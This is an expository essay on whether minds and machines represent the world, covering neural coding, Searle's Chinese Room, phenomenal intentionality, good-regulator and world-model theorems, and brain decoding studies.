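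Brette adds that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. The experimenter, who chose the lights, knows this, but the animal doesn't and has to build up its knowledge from relations between its sensory signals and its actions, such as the way a scene shifts when it turns its head. The coding metaphor also suggests that messages pass in a chain from the senses to the muscles, while real neurons affect one another in loops, and the timing of each spike matters.

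Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, says the coding metaphor leads to a bureaucratic model of the brain, in which officials pass forms along a chain of command. Someone has to read the forms, and a reader inside the brain would itself need explaining. He also asks why heart cells, which fire faster when a person runs, don't count as encoding running speed. He accepts the metaphor where the problem is one of communication, as in the optic nerve, which has to carry signals from the whole visual field through a narrow bottleneck.

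Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette mischaracterises the causal claims that neuroscientists make when they analyse codes. They think that breaking a system down in this way is coherent, and essential for building models of the brain. What Baker and colleagues say about users also answers the worry about readers. The valve on Watt's engine responds to the arms without translating their angle back into a speed, and one brain area can use another's activity in the same way. Brette is right to object that this isn't literally decoding, because a decoder recovers the original message, but neuroscientists could give up the word "decode" and still claim that one area uses information from another.

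Brette's argument supports anti-representationalism less than its proponents might expect. He thinks that perception forms an internal model, and he notes that some commentators attacked him for rejecting representations while others regretted that he had kept them. One of his objections to neural codes is that they have no structure and so can't represent relations, which defenders of structural representation could accept.

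### What researchers mean by the word

Anti-representationalists can also point to Favela and Machery's survey, in which most researchers said that cognition involves representations but hesitated to apply the word to a particular case. Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs and mailing lists. Those who completed the survey were volunteers and may not be typical. Favela and Machery excluded some of them from the analysis, such as those who couldn't say what the survey had been about.

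Respondents read about experiments in which researchers recorded activity in part of the brain while people looked at pictures of faces, houses and other objects. The respondents then rated six descriptions of that activity on a seven-point scale. Neuroscientists and psychologists were comfortable saying that the activity "responded to", "processed" or "carried information about" the stimulus. They were uncertain about "represented", "identified" and "was about". Their answers on these clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two firm camps.

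Favela and Machery also varied the details to see what would make scientists more willing to speak of representation.

| What varied in the scenario | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording came from a single neuron or a whole brain area | None found |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing if it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
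| The activity merely correlated with faces, or the area also belonged to a wider network for recognising them | None found |

Favela and Machery worry that the notion of representation is so imprecise that it leads to disputes nobody can settle. For example, some motor areas of the brain become active when people think about certain concepts. Some researchers take this activity to be part of the concept, while others consider it incidental. Researchers could reform the notion of representation by specifying how a representation must depend on the world and how the brain must use it, or they could drop it and describe the brain in causal, informational and dynamical terms.

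Favela and Machery took no side in 2023 on what to do with the word "representation". In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Favela preferred to drop it. Machery had come to doubt that philosophers can reform scientific terms, because the people who use them soon change their meaning again. Both also suggested that a loose word may be useful, since a loose sense of "gene" may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other.

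The philosopher Rosa Cao, who also took part, thinks scientists may use the word "representation" confidently in ways the survey didn't capture. Some of the hesitation also seems reasonable, because the scenarios describe activity that accompanies seeing a face, but no intervention to test whether it guides behaviour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because scientists were no more willing to speak of representation when the area belonged to a network for recognising faces.

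Unclear use of the word "representation" doesn't show that there is nothing for it to describe. Cao mentioned temperature, a concept that scientists took a very long time to make precise, though things had definite temperatures all along. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance supposed to escape from burning things, because it didn't exist, and they would have been right to give it up however carefully they had defined it. To give up representations for the same reason, we would need to know that nothing in the brain does what representations are supposed to do.

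### Tasks that seem to need representations

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio asked which behaviour would be hardest to explain without representations. One kind of problem they called "representation-hungry" requires an agent to deal with something absent, non-existent or merely possible. Herbert could use the world as its own model because the can was in front of it. When the four-room robot is in the kitchen, it can't do the same with the bedroom, because its sensors don't reach that far.

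Some tasks require an agent to respond to something abstract. A robot can avoid walls by reacting to a distance sensor. But the valuable things in a house might include a ring, a cheque and an old chair, which have no shape, colour or smell in common. The agent apparently has to group these different inputs internally before it can treat them alike.

Anti-representationalists have tried to explain some of these tasks too. In 2002 Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager gave people rods in order of increasing or decreasing length and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. To answer, people had to imagine an action without performing it. Their answers depended partly on the preceding trials, as predicted by a dynamical model similar to those used for coordination. The model helps explain when people change their answer. But people held the rod and could see the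 object, so the task doesn't show how someone could deal with something they can't perceive.

A more general reply is that an absent thing can affect behaviour through changes it caused in the past. A rat that often found food on the left may turn left because the experience altered its brain, just as a path worn across a field guides walkers without representing where they are going. This account is plausible for habits but harder to apply to a trip an agent has never made, like the four-room robot's first journey from the kitchen to the bedroom.

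Bechtel suspects that many tasks thought to need higher-level representations don't need them, and he credits the dynamical approach with making researchers check. The approach works best when an agent stays in contact with the things it is responding to, as in keeping a steady speed, coordinating limbs, avoiding obstacles or running to catch a ball. It has yet to explain how people and animals plan new routes, sort things by abstract properties or act on thoughts about things that don't exist. Suzy's trip to Graceland is especially hard to explain this way, because Elvis isn't there for her to be dynamically coupled to.

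## The view that only conscious minds represent in their own right

Suzy can think about Elvis even though he is dead. Some philosophers say she can do this because she is conscious, and that her thought is about him because of what it is like for her to think of him. On their view, a system without experiences has no thoughts of its own about anything, however intelligently it behaves. The American philosopher John Searle defended a version of this view, though his most famous argument is about understanding and hardly mentions experience.

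### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people do. His example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had designed to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers infer that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, using stored information about restaurants.

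Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the ones he is given, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he passes out answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers English questions about English stories equally well. He knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but he has no idea that the Chinese stories are about food. He does everything that a computer running the rules as a program would do, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

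In Searle's view, any aboutness a computer seems to have is derived intentionality, which comes from the people who program and use it. He holds that human thoughts have original intentionality because brains have the causal power to produce it, just as mammary glands have the power to produce milk. Martians with brains made of different stuff might have this power too. Searle doesn't identify which features of the brain provide it.

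This is a good argument against the claim that a program alone is enough for content, but Dretske, Millikan and Shea don't make that claim. They could reply that the symbols in the room lack the right connections with hamburgers, and that a system with those connections would represent hamburgers.

### The system, the robot and the water pipes

The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

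This answer is too quick, because the man's ignorance of Chinese may not tell us much about the states that produce the Chinese answers. Those answers might praise burnt hamburgers when the man hates them, in which case they don't express his opinions. Searle objects that the only reason to credit a second system, distinct from the man, with understanding is that its inputs and outputs match a Chinese speaker's. He adds that we could also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks a stomach understands anything. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the right behaviour is enough. But someone who also requires, for example, that a system use a correspondence between the structure of its internal states and the structure of what they represent has an independent reason to treat the second system differently from the stomach.

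Other critics propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that he could do the computer's work there too, without knowing that some symbols come from a camera and others move the robot's legs. Suppose a man inside the four-room robot looks up pairs of symbols in a rulebook instead of letting activity spread along the links. The robot still gets from the kitchen to its charger in the bedroom, though the man doesn't know that it is in a house. A defender of structural representation would say that the pairs represent doors, because they match the doors and the robot depends on the match. Searle would say that they mean nothing to the man or the robot. The example doesn't show which of them is right, because they disagree about whether a representation has to mean something to someone.

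Searle gives a similar answer to the suggestion that a computer could simulate every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could do the same with water pipes, turning a valve for each synapse, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He adds that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But some simulations reproduce what they simulate. A computer that simulates an adding machine produces real sums, and understanding might be more like adding than like rain. Searle later denied that even an adding machine adds, except in relation to the people who use it.

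### Whether anything computes without an observer

In his Chinese Room argument, Searle took for granted that computers manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argues that whether something manipulates symbols also depends on an observer. A computer's circuits contain voltages, and people choose to treat some of them as 0s and others as 1s. On the standard definition of computation, he thinks, we could treat almost anything this way. Even the wall behind him would count as running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program.

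Some philosophers think a better definition excludes the wall. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that whether a system carries out a procedure depends on its causes, its mechanisms or what it would have done in other circumstances. If you had pressed a different key, a computer running Wordstar would have gone into a different state, as the program requires. We have no reason to expect the wall to do the same, because we picked out the pattern to fit a single run.

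Searle accepts that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but thinks the main problem would remain. We might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one. Similarly, a pattern in the brain would be a computation only for someone who interpreted it that way. Marr says that vision produces a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads that description.

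Brette raised the same worry about neural codes, and Baker and colleagues' point about users answers it here too. The comparison with chairs is also weak, because Searle himself says that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone regards them as pumps, and defenders of teleosemantics think brain states can have functions in the same way. His case is better for labels, as Shagrir's gate shows, but the robot arm moves in the same way whichever voltage we read as 1. Theories that base content on causes, functions or structure can start from facts like this, even if computation depends on an observer.

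### Experience as the source of content

Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) write in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that philosophers in recent decades widely assumed that consciousness and aboutness were independent. The phenomenal intentionality theory rejects this assumption. "Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling pain. In its usual form, the theory holds that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and that all other aboutness comes at least partly from the aboutness of those states. Angela Mendelovici defends a stronger version, on which only the first kind of aboutness is genuine.

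Terence Horgan and John Tienson start with the example of seeing a red pen on a table. The red looks like a property of something at a certain place in the room, and it is hard to imagine having exactly this experience without it seeming to you that something red is there. Charles Siewert adds that such an experience is accurate if things are as they look and inaccurate if they aren't, without anyone having to interpret it. The theory therefore allows for misrepresentation.

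Brian Loar and others appeal to a brain in a vat that is physically identical to a living woman's brain and receives the same stimulation from a computer. The woman believes that she is lying on a beach. Intuitively, the brain in the vat also believes that it is lying on a beach, and is wrong. If it has never been near a beach, its belief can't get its content from past contact with beaches. Swampman isn't a problem for this view either, because if he is conscious, he can think about things from his first moment. But many people who think content depends on causes or history will reject these intuitions.

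Defenders also argue that only experience can make content determinate. Undetached rabbit parts are in front of you whenever a rabbit is, so it is hard to see how causes or functions could make your thought about the rabbit rather than its parts. The same problem arises with arithmetic. Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus". In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), quus gives the same results as plus unless either number is 57 or more, when the answer is always 5. If you have only added smaller numbers, all your past answers fit both operations, but 60 plus 70 is 130 and 60 quus 70 is 5. Kripke argued that your dispositions don't settle which operation you mean either, because they are finite. Yet you surely mean plus. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality conclude that what it is like to think of addition, or of rabbits, determines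 which you mean.

This view requires thoughts to have an experiential character of their own, beyond any words or images that come with them. Horgan and Tienson say that "Visiting relatives can be boring" feels different depending on whether you take it to be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. Sceptics reply that the difference lies in the accompanying images, since you might picture your aunt's sofa for one reading and your own for the other. Mendelovici therefore compares thoughts about a figure with a thousand sides and one with a million, which you would picture the same way because both look like circles. But even if thinking about addition has a special feeling, it is hard to see how that feeling could determine the right answer for every pair of numbers, including those you have never considered.

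The argument also implies that experience is something over and above the physical facts. If the physical facts don't determine whether you are thinking about rabbits or rabbit parts, but your experience does, then the physical facts don't determine your experience either. Although Adam Pautz defends phenomenal intentionality, he objects to the argument partly for this reason. Someone who thinks that the brain determines experience should reject the claim that the physical facts leave content undetermined, because if the brain determines experience and experience determines content, the brain determines content too.

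### Thoughts and perceptions without experience

According to Searle's connection principle, a state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. Five minutes ago you probably believed that monkeys like bananas, though you weren't thinking about monkeys. Searle explains such beliefs as dispositions to have conscious thoughts.

Searle starts from the fact that we always think of things in some particular way. Someone may want to meet Superman but not Clark Kent, though they are the same man. Searle thinks that only consciousness, and not facts about neurons or behaviour, can determine which way someone is thinking of the man. If he is right, much of what cognitive scientists call unconscious representation, such as the rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers, isn't about anything.

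Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle has no version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. If he means only that someone could consciously have a thought with the same content, linguists can agree, since they consciously think about rules of grammar in their work. If he means that the very same state could have been conscious, he may be wrong. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. On one account, this is because the word's internal representation is active, but not enough to reach consciousness. Remembering the word changes the representation's effects so much that the conscious state may be a different one. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether these unconscious states count as mental.

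Blindsight is a harder case. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested a man, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He said he saw nothing in part of his visual field, but when they asked him to guess, he could point to lights there and usually tell a horizontal line from a vertical one. Some state of his brain was apparently guiding his hand to the lights, and on most theories based on function or structure, that state could represent where the lights were.

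Searle could say that the injury blocked a state that would otherwise have been conscious, though this sounds like the weak version of his principle. Others who tie content to experience treat unconscious states in one of three ways:

- Mendelovici denies that they are really about anything, but agrees that it can be useful to treat them as if they were.
- David Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some of them may be experiences of which we are unaware.
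- Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational and well-informed interpreter would give it, so its aboutness derives from that interpreter's conscious thoughts.

Kriegel's account is the easiest to reconcile with ordinary research on vision, but it implies that D.B.'s unconscious states depend on an interpreter for their meaning, as printed words do. Mendelovici's account avoids this, but if she is right, we can't literally explain a badly aimed reach by saying that D.B.'s brain misrepresented the light's position.

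### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett denies that anyone has original intentionality. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988) discusses a vending machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. It also enters this state for some worthless metal discs, which counts as an error only because the machine's makers and owners want it to accept quarters. If they move it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size, weight and composition, it correctly enters the same state for those coins, and entering it for an American quarter would now be a mistake.

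Searle and Fodor would agree about the machine, but they think people are different. Suppose Jones sees a "schmorse", an animal that looks just like a horse, on another planet. On their view, there is a fact about whether he thinks it is a horse, even if no one can discover it. Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the machine. He imagines someone who builds a robot to protect their sleeping body until 2401. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger, but its goals derive from its builder's. He argues that natural selection similarly produced us as machines for preserving genes, so our intentionality is derived too.

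The word "derived" is used here for two different relations. Printed words get their meaning from people who already have thoughts, but natural selection involves no thoughts, so any content it gives the frog's state is original in the usual sense. Dennett has a stronger point about determinacy. He agrees with defenders of phenomenal intentionality that selection doesn't fully determine some contents, but he concludes that often nothing determines what we think, whereas they conclude that something other than selection must.

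### What follows for artificial systems

On the phenomenal view, the four-room robot's links can match the doors and guide it to its charger without being about anything for the robot. An experimenter who cuts a link and correctly predicts the robot's detour has learned what the link tracks and does. We would also have to know whether the robot is conscious to find out whether the link is about a door in its own right. Even if the robot is conscious, its experiences might have nothing to do with doors. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness alone wouldn't give a language model's words a meaning of their own.

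This doesn't rule out artificial minds. Campero and colleagues describe computational functionalism, the popular view that the way a system processes information determines whether it is conscious. If that is right, a suitable computer could have experiences, and so perhaps thoughts with original content. Someone who rejects computational functionalism can still allow that a computer might be conscious if its hardware has the right physical features. Searle denies only that a program could be enough by itself.

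In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that large language models meet the main conditions that naturalistic theories set for representation. They leave aside theories that base content on primitive facts about experience, because it is hard to say whether an AI system has experiences. Their argument therefore won't persuade someone who holds such a theory, even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right about everything that happens inside the models.

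Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the question matters morally. On one important account, you harm someone by frustrating their desires, and a desire has to be for something. If all original content comes from experience, a system that has never been conscious has no desires of its own, however persistently it pursues a goal. If function or structure is enough for content, a system without experiences could perhaps have desires, but they allow that it might still need to be conscious before anyone could harm it.

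## Whether successful behaviour requires a model of the world

Rodney Brooks thought that a robot could do without a model of its surroundings because it could always sense them again. A family of mathematical results supports the opposite conclusion, that any agent that performs well enough must contain a model of its environment, however it is built. If that is right, we can learn something about an agent's internal structure just by measuring its success.

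### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that chooses an action while the rest of a system is in some state. The system might be a house and the weather around it, with a heating controller as the regulator and the warmth of the house as the outcome. Their proof makes four assumptions:

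- An action taken in a given state always has the same outcome.
- Each state of the system occurs with a fixed probability.
- The regulator can respond to the state itself, which in effect gives it perfect information.
- A regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible.

Suppose the house is comfortable on 90 per cent of days and chilly on 10 per cent, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0.47 bits. On equally cold days, the controller sometimes turns the heating up, which makes the house comfortable, and sometimes does nothing, which leaves it chilly. If always turning the heating up on those days would change the split to 95 and 5 per cent, the entropy would fall to 0.29 bits, so the controller was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It might still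 choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function *h* of the state.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this function exists. They conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to keep its owner alive efficiently. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that Conant and Ashby's paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

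The function *h* is a very weak kind of model. A list that pairs "cold" with "heating on" and "hot" with "heating off" qualifies. So does a function that gives every state the same action, as when a controller does nothing all year because the cellar it regulates stays at 12 degrees anyway. A controller can also achieve low entropy with bad results, since one that kept the house at exactly 5 degrees all winter would count as perfect. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, allows chance to affect the outcome, but the objection to the word "model" still applies.

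### Memory and varying tasks

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. He repairs the theorem in two steps. He first lets the regulator work from evidence, such as a thermometer reading, and judges outcomes by how good they are rather than how predictable. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it worked out the probability of each state from the evidence and chose its action from those probabilities alone. But a controller could behave in the same way by going straight from the reading to the action, without working out any probabilities.

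In the second step, the regulator receives evidence, keeps a record of it, and only later learns its task. Suppose that in the morning the four-room robot hears noises that bear on whether the door between the hall and the bedroom is open. In the evening, it is sent from the hall to the bedroom. The direct route takes 1 minute if the door is open and 11 minutes if it is closed, because the robot then has to wait for help. If the noises indicate a 60 per cent chance that the door is open, the direct route takes 5 minutes on average. At 70 per cent, it takes 4. On an evening when the route through the study takes 4.5 minutes, the robot should take that route in the first case and the direct route in the second. It can do this only if its record of the morning differs between the two cases.

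Wentworth assumes a set of possible tasks in which at least one task requires different actions whenever two bodies of evidence support different probabilities. An optimal regulator's record must then differ whenever the evidence supports different probabilities. If the record also contains as little information as possible, to save storage, it makes no other distinctions. Its possible states therefore correspond one to one with the sets of probabilities that the evidence could support.

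This is a much better reason to speak of a model, because the record is a state inside the regulator and affects what the regulator does. But the theorem covers only optimal regulators that waste no memory, and brains and trained networks are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. The correspondence is also weaker than the one defenders of structural representation have in mind. The robot could record 60 per cent as the letter Q and 70 per cent as the letter B, and no relation between the letters would reflect that 70 is more than 60.

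### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow the agent to be far from optimal, yet recover a more definite model from it. This world model is an approximate table of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment will be in state s′ after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and doesn't choose at random.

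The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* of these. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent has to satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

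The number δ is an upper bound on the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose a door in the robot's house sticks, so that a push opens it with probability 0.7, and we want to find this number from the robot's choices alone. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep and then push the door 10 times, with the door opening at most *k* times, or it can flash a light and then push 10 times, with the door opening more than *k* times. The door swings shut after each push, and the robot can't affect how often it opens, so in choosing to beep or flash, the robot is betting on whether the door will open more than *k* times.

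| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

As we raise *k*, a robot that always makes the better bet switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 7. This is the median number of openings in 10 tries, so dividing it by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of an opening. Richens and colleagues also use a version that subtracts 0.5 from the median before dividing, which gives 0.65. Neither version can be exact in general, because any probability from about 0.645 to 0.741 would produce the same switch. With 100 tries, a switch at 70 narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704.

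A less capable robot gives a rougher estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot needs only half the best possible chance of success, so its first "at most" bet could come at 6, 7 or 8. Richens and colleagues prove that in general

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ the estimate. A bet on 10 tries is a goal of depth 21, because each try requires the robot to reach the door and push it and then requires a particular result, and the opening beep or flash adds one more. For the sticking door, the largest possible errors are:

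| Tries | Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

So even a robot that does only a tenth as well as possible reveals the probability quite accurately if it can handle long enough goals, because bad bets on many tries almost never win. In 1,000 pushes, the chance of at most 650 openings is about 3 in 10,000, so a robot that bet on this would fall below even the lowest of these standards. Rare events are an exception. If a door opened once in 1,000 pushes, a robot that only handled bets on 10 tries could do perfectly well by treating it as always shut.

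Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but the procedure still worked if they did well on average. Because these agents planned with explicit models they had learned, the experiment tests the recovery procedure but isn't evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

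### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. If the robot only has to open the door on its next move, it needs to know just whether pushing is more likely to work than pulling. It would push whether the chances were 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.07 and 0.02. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any limit on a transition probability, because all its actions might be equally good, and then any choice would be optimal whatever the probability was.

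The variety of goals also matters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single goal carries *n* log *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is far too little to determine the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities.

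These exceptions help explain why Watt's governor seems to need no model. It has one task and responds from moment to moment. Brooks's can-collecting robot had a narrow task too, so its success is compatible with the theorem. The theorem does contradict the hope that the same approach could produce an agent able to pursue almost any long goal.

### Chance and hidden states

Real agents sometimes act at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because a robot that settled every bet by tossing a coin would win half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would reveal nothing.

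Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. We could ask the robot to bet on either "the next three pushes all open the door" or "the next push fails". The chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so it should bet on the three openings. With four openings instead of three, the first chance falls to 0.24, so the robot should bet on the failure. From these two choices alone, we can work out that the probability of a push opening the door lies between about 0.68 and 0.72.

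Cifuentes proves that the procedure extends to hidden states, even if the agent can't tell any state from any other. Such a robot can wander at random, push whenever it happens to be at the door, and win its bet without ever finding out that it won. Only its first choice depends on how likely the door is to open. This works because the goals refer to the real states of the house. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the robot observes, the robot could be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities.

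*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a different approach to hidden states and requires good performance only on average. Suppose that the robot comes to the same closed door on two evenings, and on one of them it heard the lock click a minute earlier. A push opens the door 10 per cent of the time after a click, and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. If the robot's memory is the same on both evenings, it has to make the same bet on whether a push will open the door. It then wins 50 per cent of its bets on average when it could have won 90 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its possible success. An agent that does better must have a memory that differs between the two histories.

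Simple bets don't reveal everything that a memory contains. If the door opens more than half the time, the right bet is that it will open, whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi shows that we can recover the probability by offering a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with known odds, and then varying those odds. He also stresses that what an agent has to distinguish depends on its tasks, so the robot doesn't need to remember the click if nobody ever sends it through that door.

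Someone who poses all these bets also tells the agent what its task is. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent sees only its own history of observations and actions, so any information it has about how its world works must be in its memory.

### Whether a recovered model is a representation

Interpretivists can welcome these results. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the good regulator theorem in which an observer supplies the model. The observer decides which combined states of agent and environment are good, and picks out a set of good ones that the pair never leaves. For each state of the agent, the observer finds the environment states that occur with it in this set, and interprets the agent as believing that the environment is in one of them. For example, a night light is on only in states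 where it is dark, so the observer can interpret the light, when on, as believing that it is dark. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensory input.

By this standard every good regulator has a model, and so does a doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call models like the doorstop's trivial because the "belief" never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she uses clues to rule out suspects. Like Dennett, they hold that the observer chooses the interpretation but the patterns that make it possible are real.

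The figure of 0.7 for the sticking door depends less on the observer, since the robot would have done badly if its bets had fitted a very different number. But Richens and colleagues start from a list of states drawn up by the researcher, and they would recover the same probabilities whether the list referred to doors or to gaps wide enough for the robot. The theorem therefore can't help decide whether the frog's state R means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing".

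A defender of structural representation will want to know what goes on inside the robot. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, about agents that adapt to changes in their environment, "says nothing about how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent".

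A robot could in principle make all the right bets by looking them up. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, so 10 bets on each come to 20,000 entries, few enough for any computer to store. We could recover the probability of 0.7 from this list, but no state of the robot would stand for it, because it would be spread over ten entries that had no effect on one another. The robot would contain the information without exploiting any match between its internal structure and the house.

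There is good reason to expect a very general agent to do more than make these bets, and to contain a model of the transitions. The number of goals up to a given depth grows so fast that listing them all soon becomes impractical. A compact agent would have to work out its actions from something smaller, and a model of the transitions is a natural candidate. But this argument relies on the limits of memory, which the theorem doesn't mention. The results about memory go further than the theorem because they constrain states that guide the agent's choices. However, they only determine which histories the agent must distinguish, not how its memory states are related to one another.

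Another difficulty is that a representation must be able to be wrong, whereas the recovered model has to be roughly right because the theorem applies to agents that do well. Richens and colleagues have a variant that allows for error, in which the agent does well by the standards of its own model. If the robot switched at 4 instead of 7, we could conclude that it was treating the door as opening 40 per cent of the time. But they acknowledge that this variant assumes the agent has a model, so it can't also prove that there is one.

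Anti-representationalists can accept all the mathematics and still say that covariation between the robot's choices and the door's behaviour is not enough for content. Their position is easier to defend for the robot with the list than for one that stores the figure 0.7 and calculates every bet from it. The recovery procedure can't distinguish these two robots, because they make the same choices. But changing one entry in the first robot's list would alter only one bet, while changing the second robot's stored figure to 0.4 would make it switch at 4 in every such series of 10 pushes and might lead it to avoid routes through the door.

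## What experiments on brains show beyond correlation

We could tell the two betting robots apart by changing a number inside each, and neuroscientists run similar tests on animals. They record from brain cells, form a hypothesis about what the activity stands for, then alter the activity and see whether the animal behaves as if the world had changed.

The main theories of representation suggest four things to check: whether the activity carries information about the world, whether the animal uses it, whether the activity can be wrong in a way that explains the animal's mistakes, and whether its structure matches the world's in a way the animal uses.

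### Why decoding is not enough

Much of the evidence about the human brain comes from decoding. In a typical study, people look at stripes tilted one way or the other while a scanner measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. If a program can learn to tell the tilt from the recorded patterns, the patterns carry information about it.

Researchers often then conclude that the patterns represent the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this step the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is mistaken. Its defenders usually argue that the program only adds up its inputs with different weights, which a single neuron could also do, so the brain can probably read whatever the program can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that such a program will use any difference that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too.

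Successfully decoding motion from scans of a brain area reveals little about how neurons there encode it. Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. But in one scanning study, a program that decoded motion was right 86 per cent of the time using the primary visual cortex and only 65 per cent of the time using MT. The program was probably using a bias in the early visual areas that scanners can detect but that has little to do with how neurons there encode motion. Failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that certain areas carry information about whose face the animal is seeing, but a program using scans of the same areas couldn't extract it.

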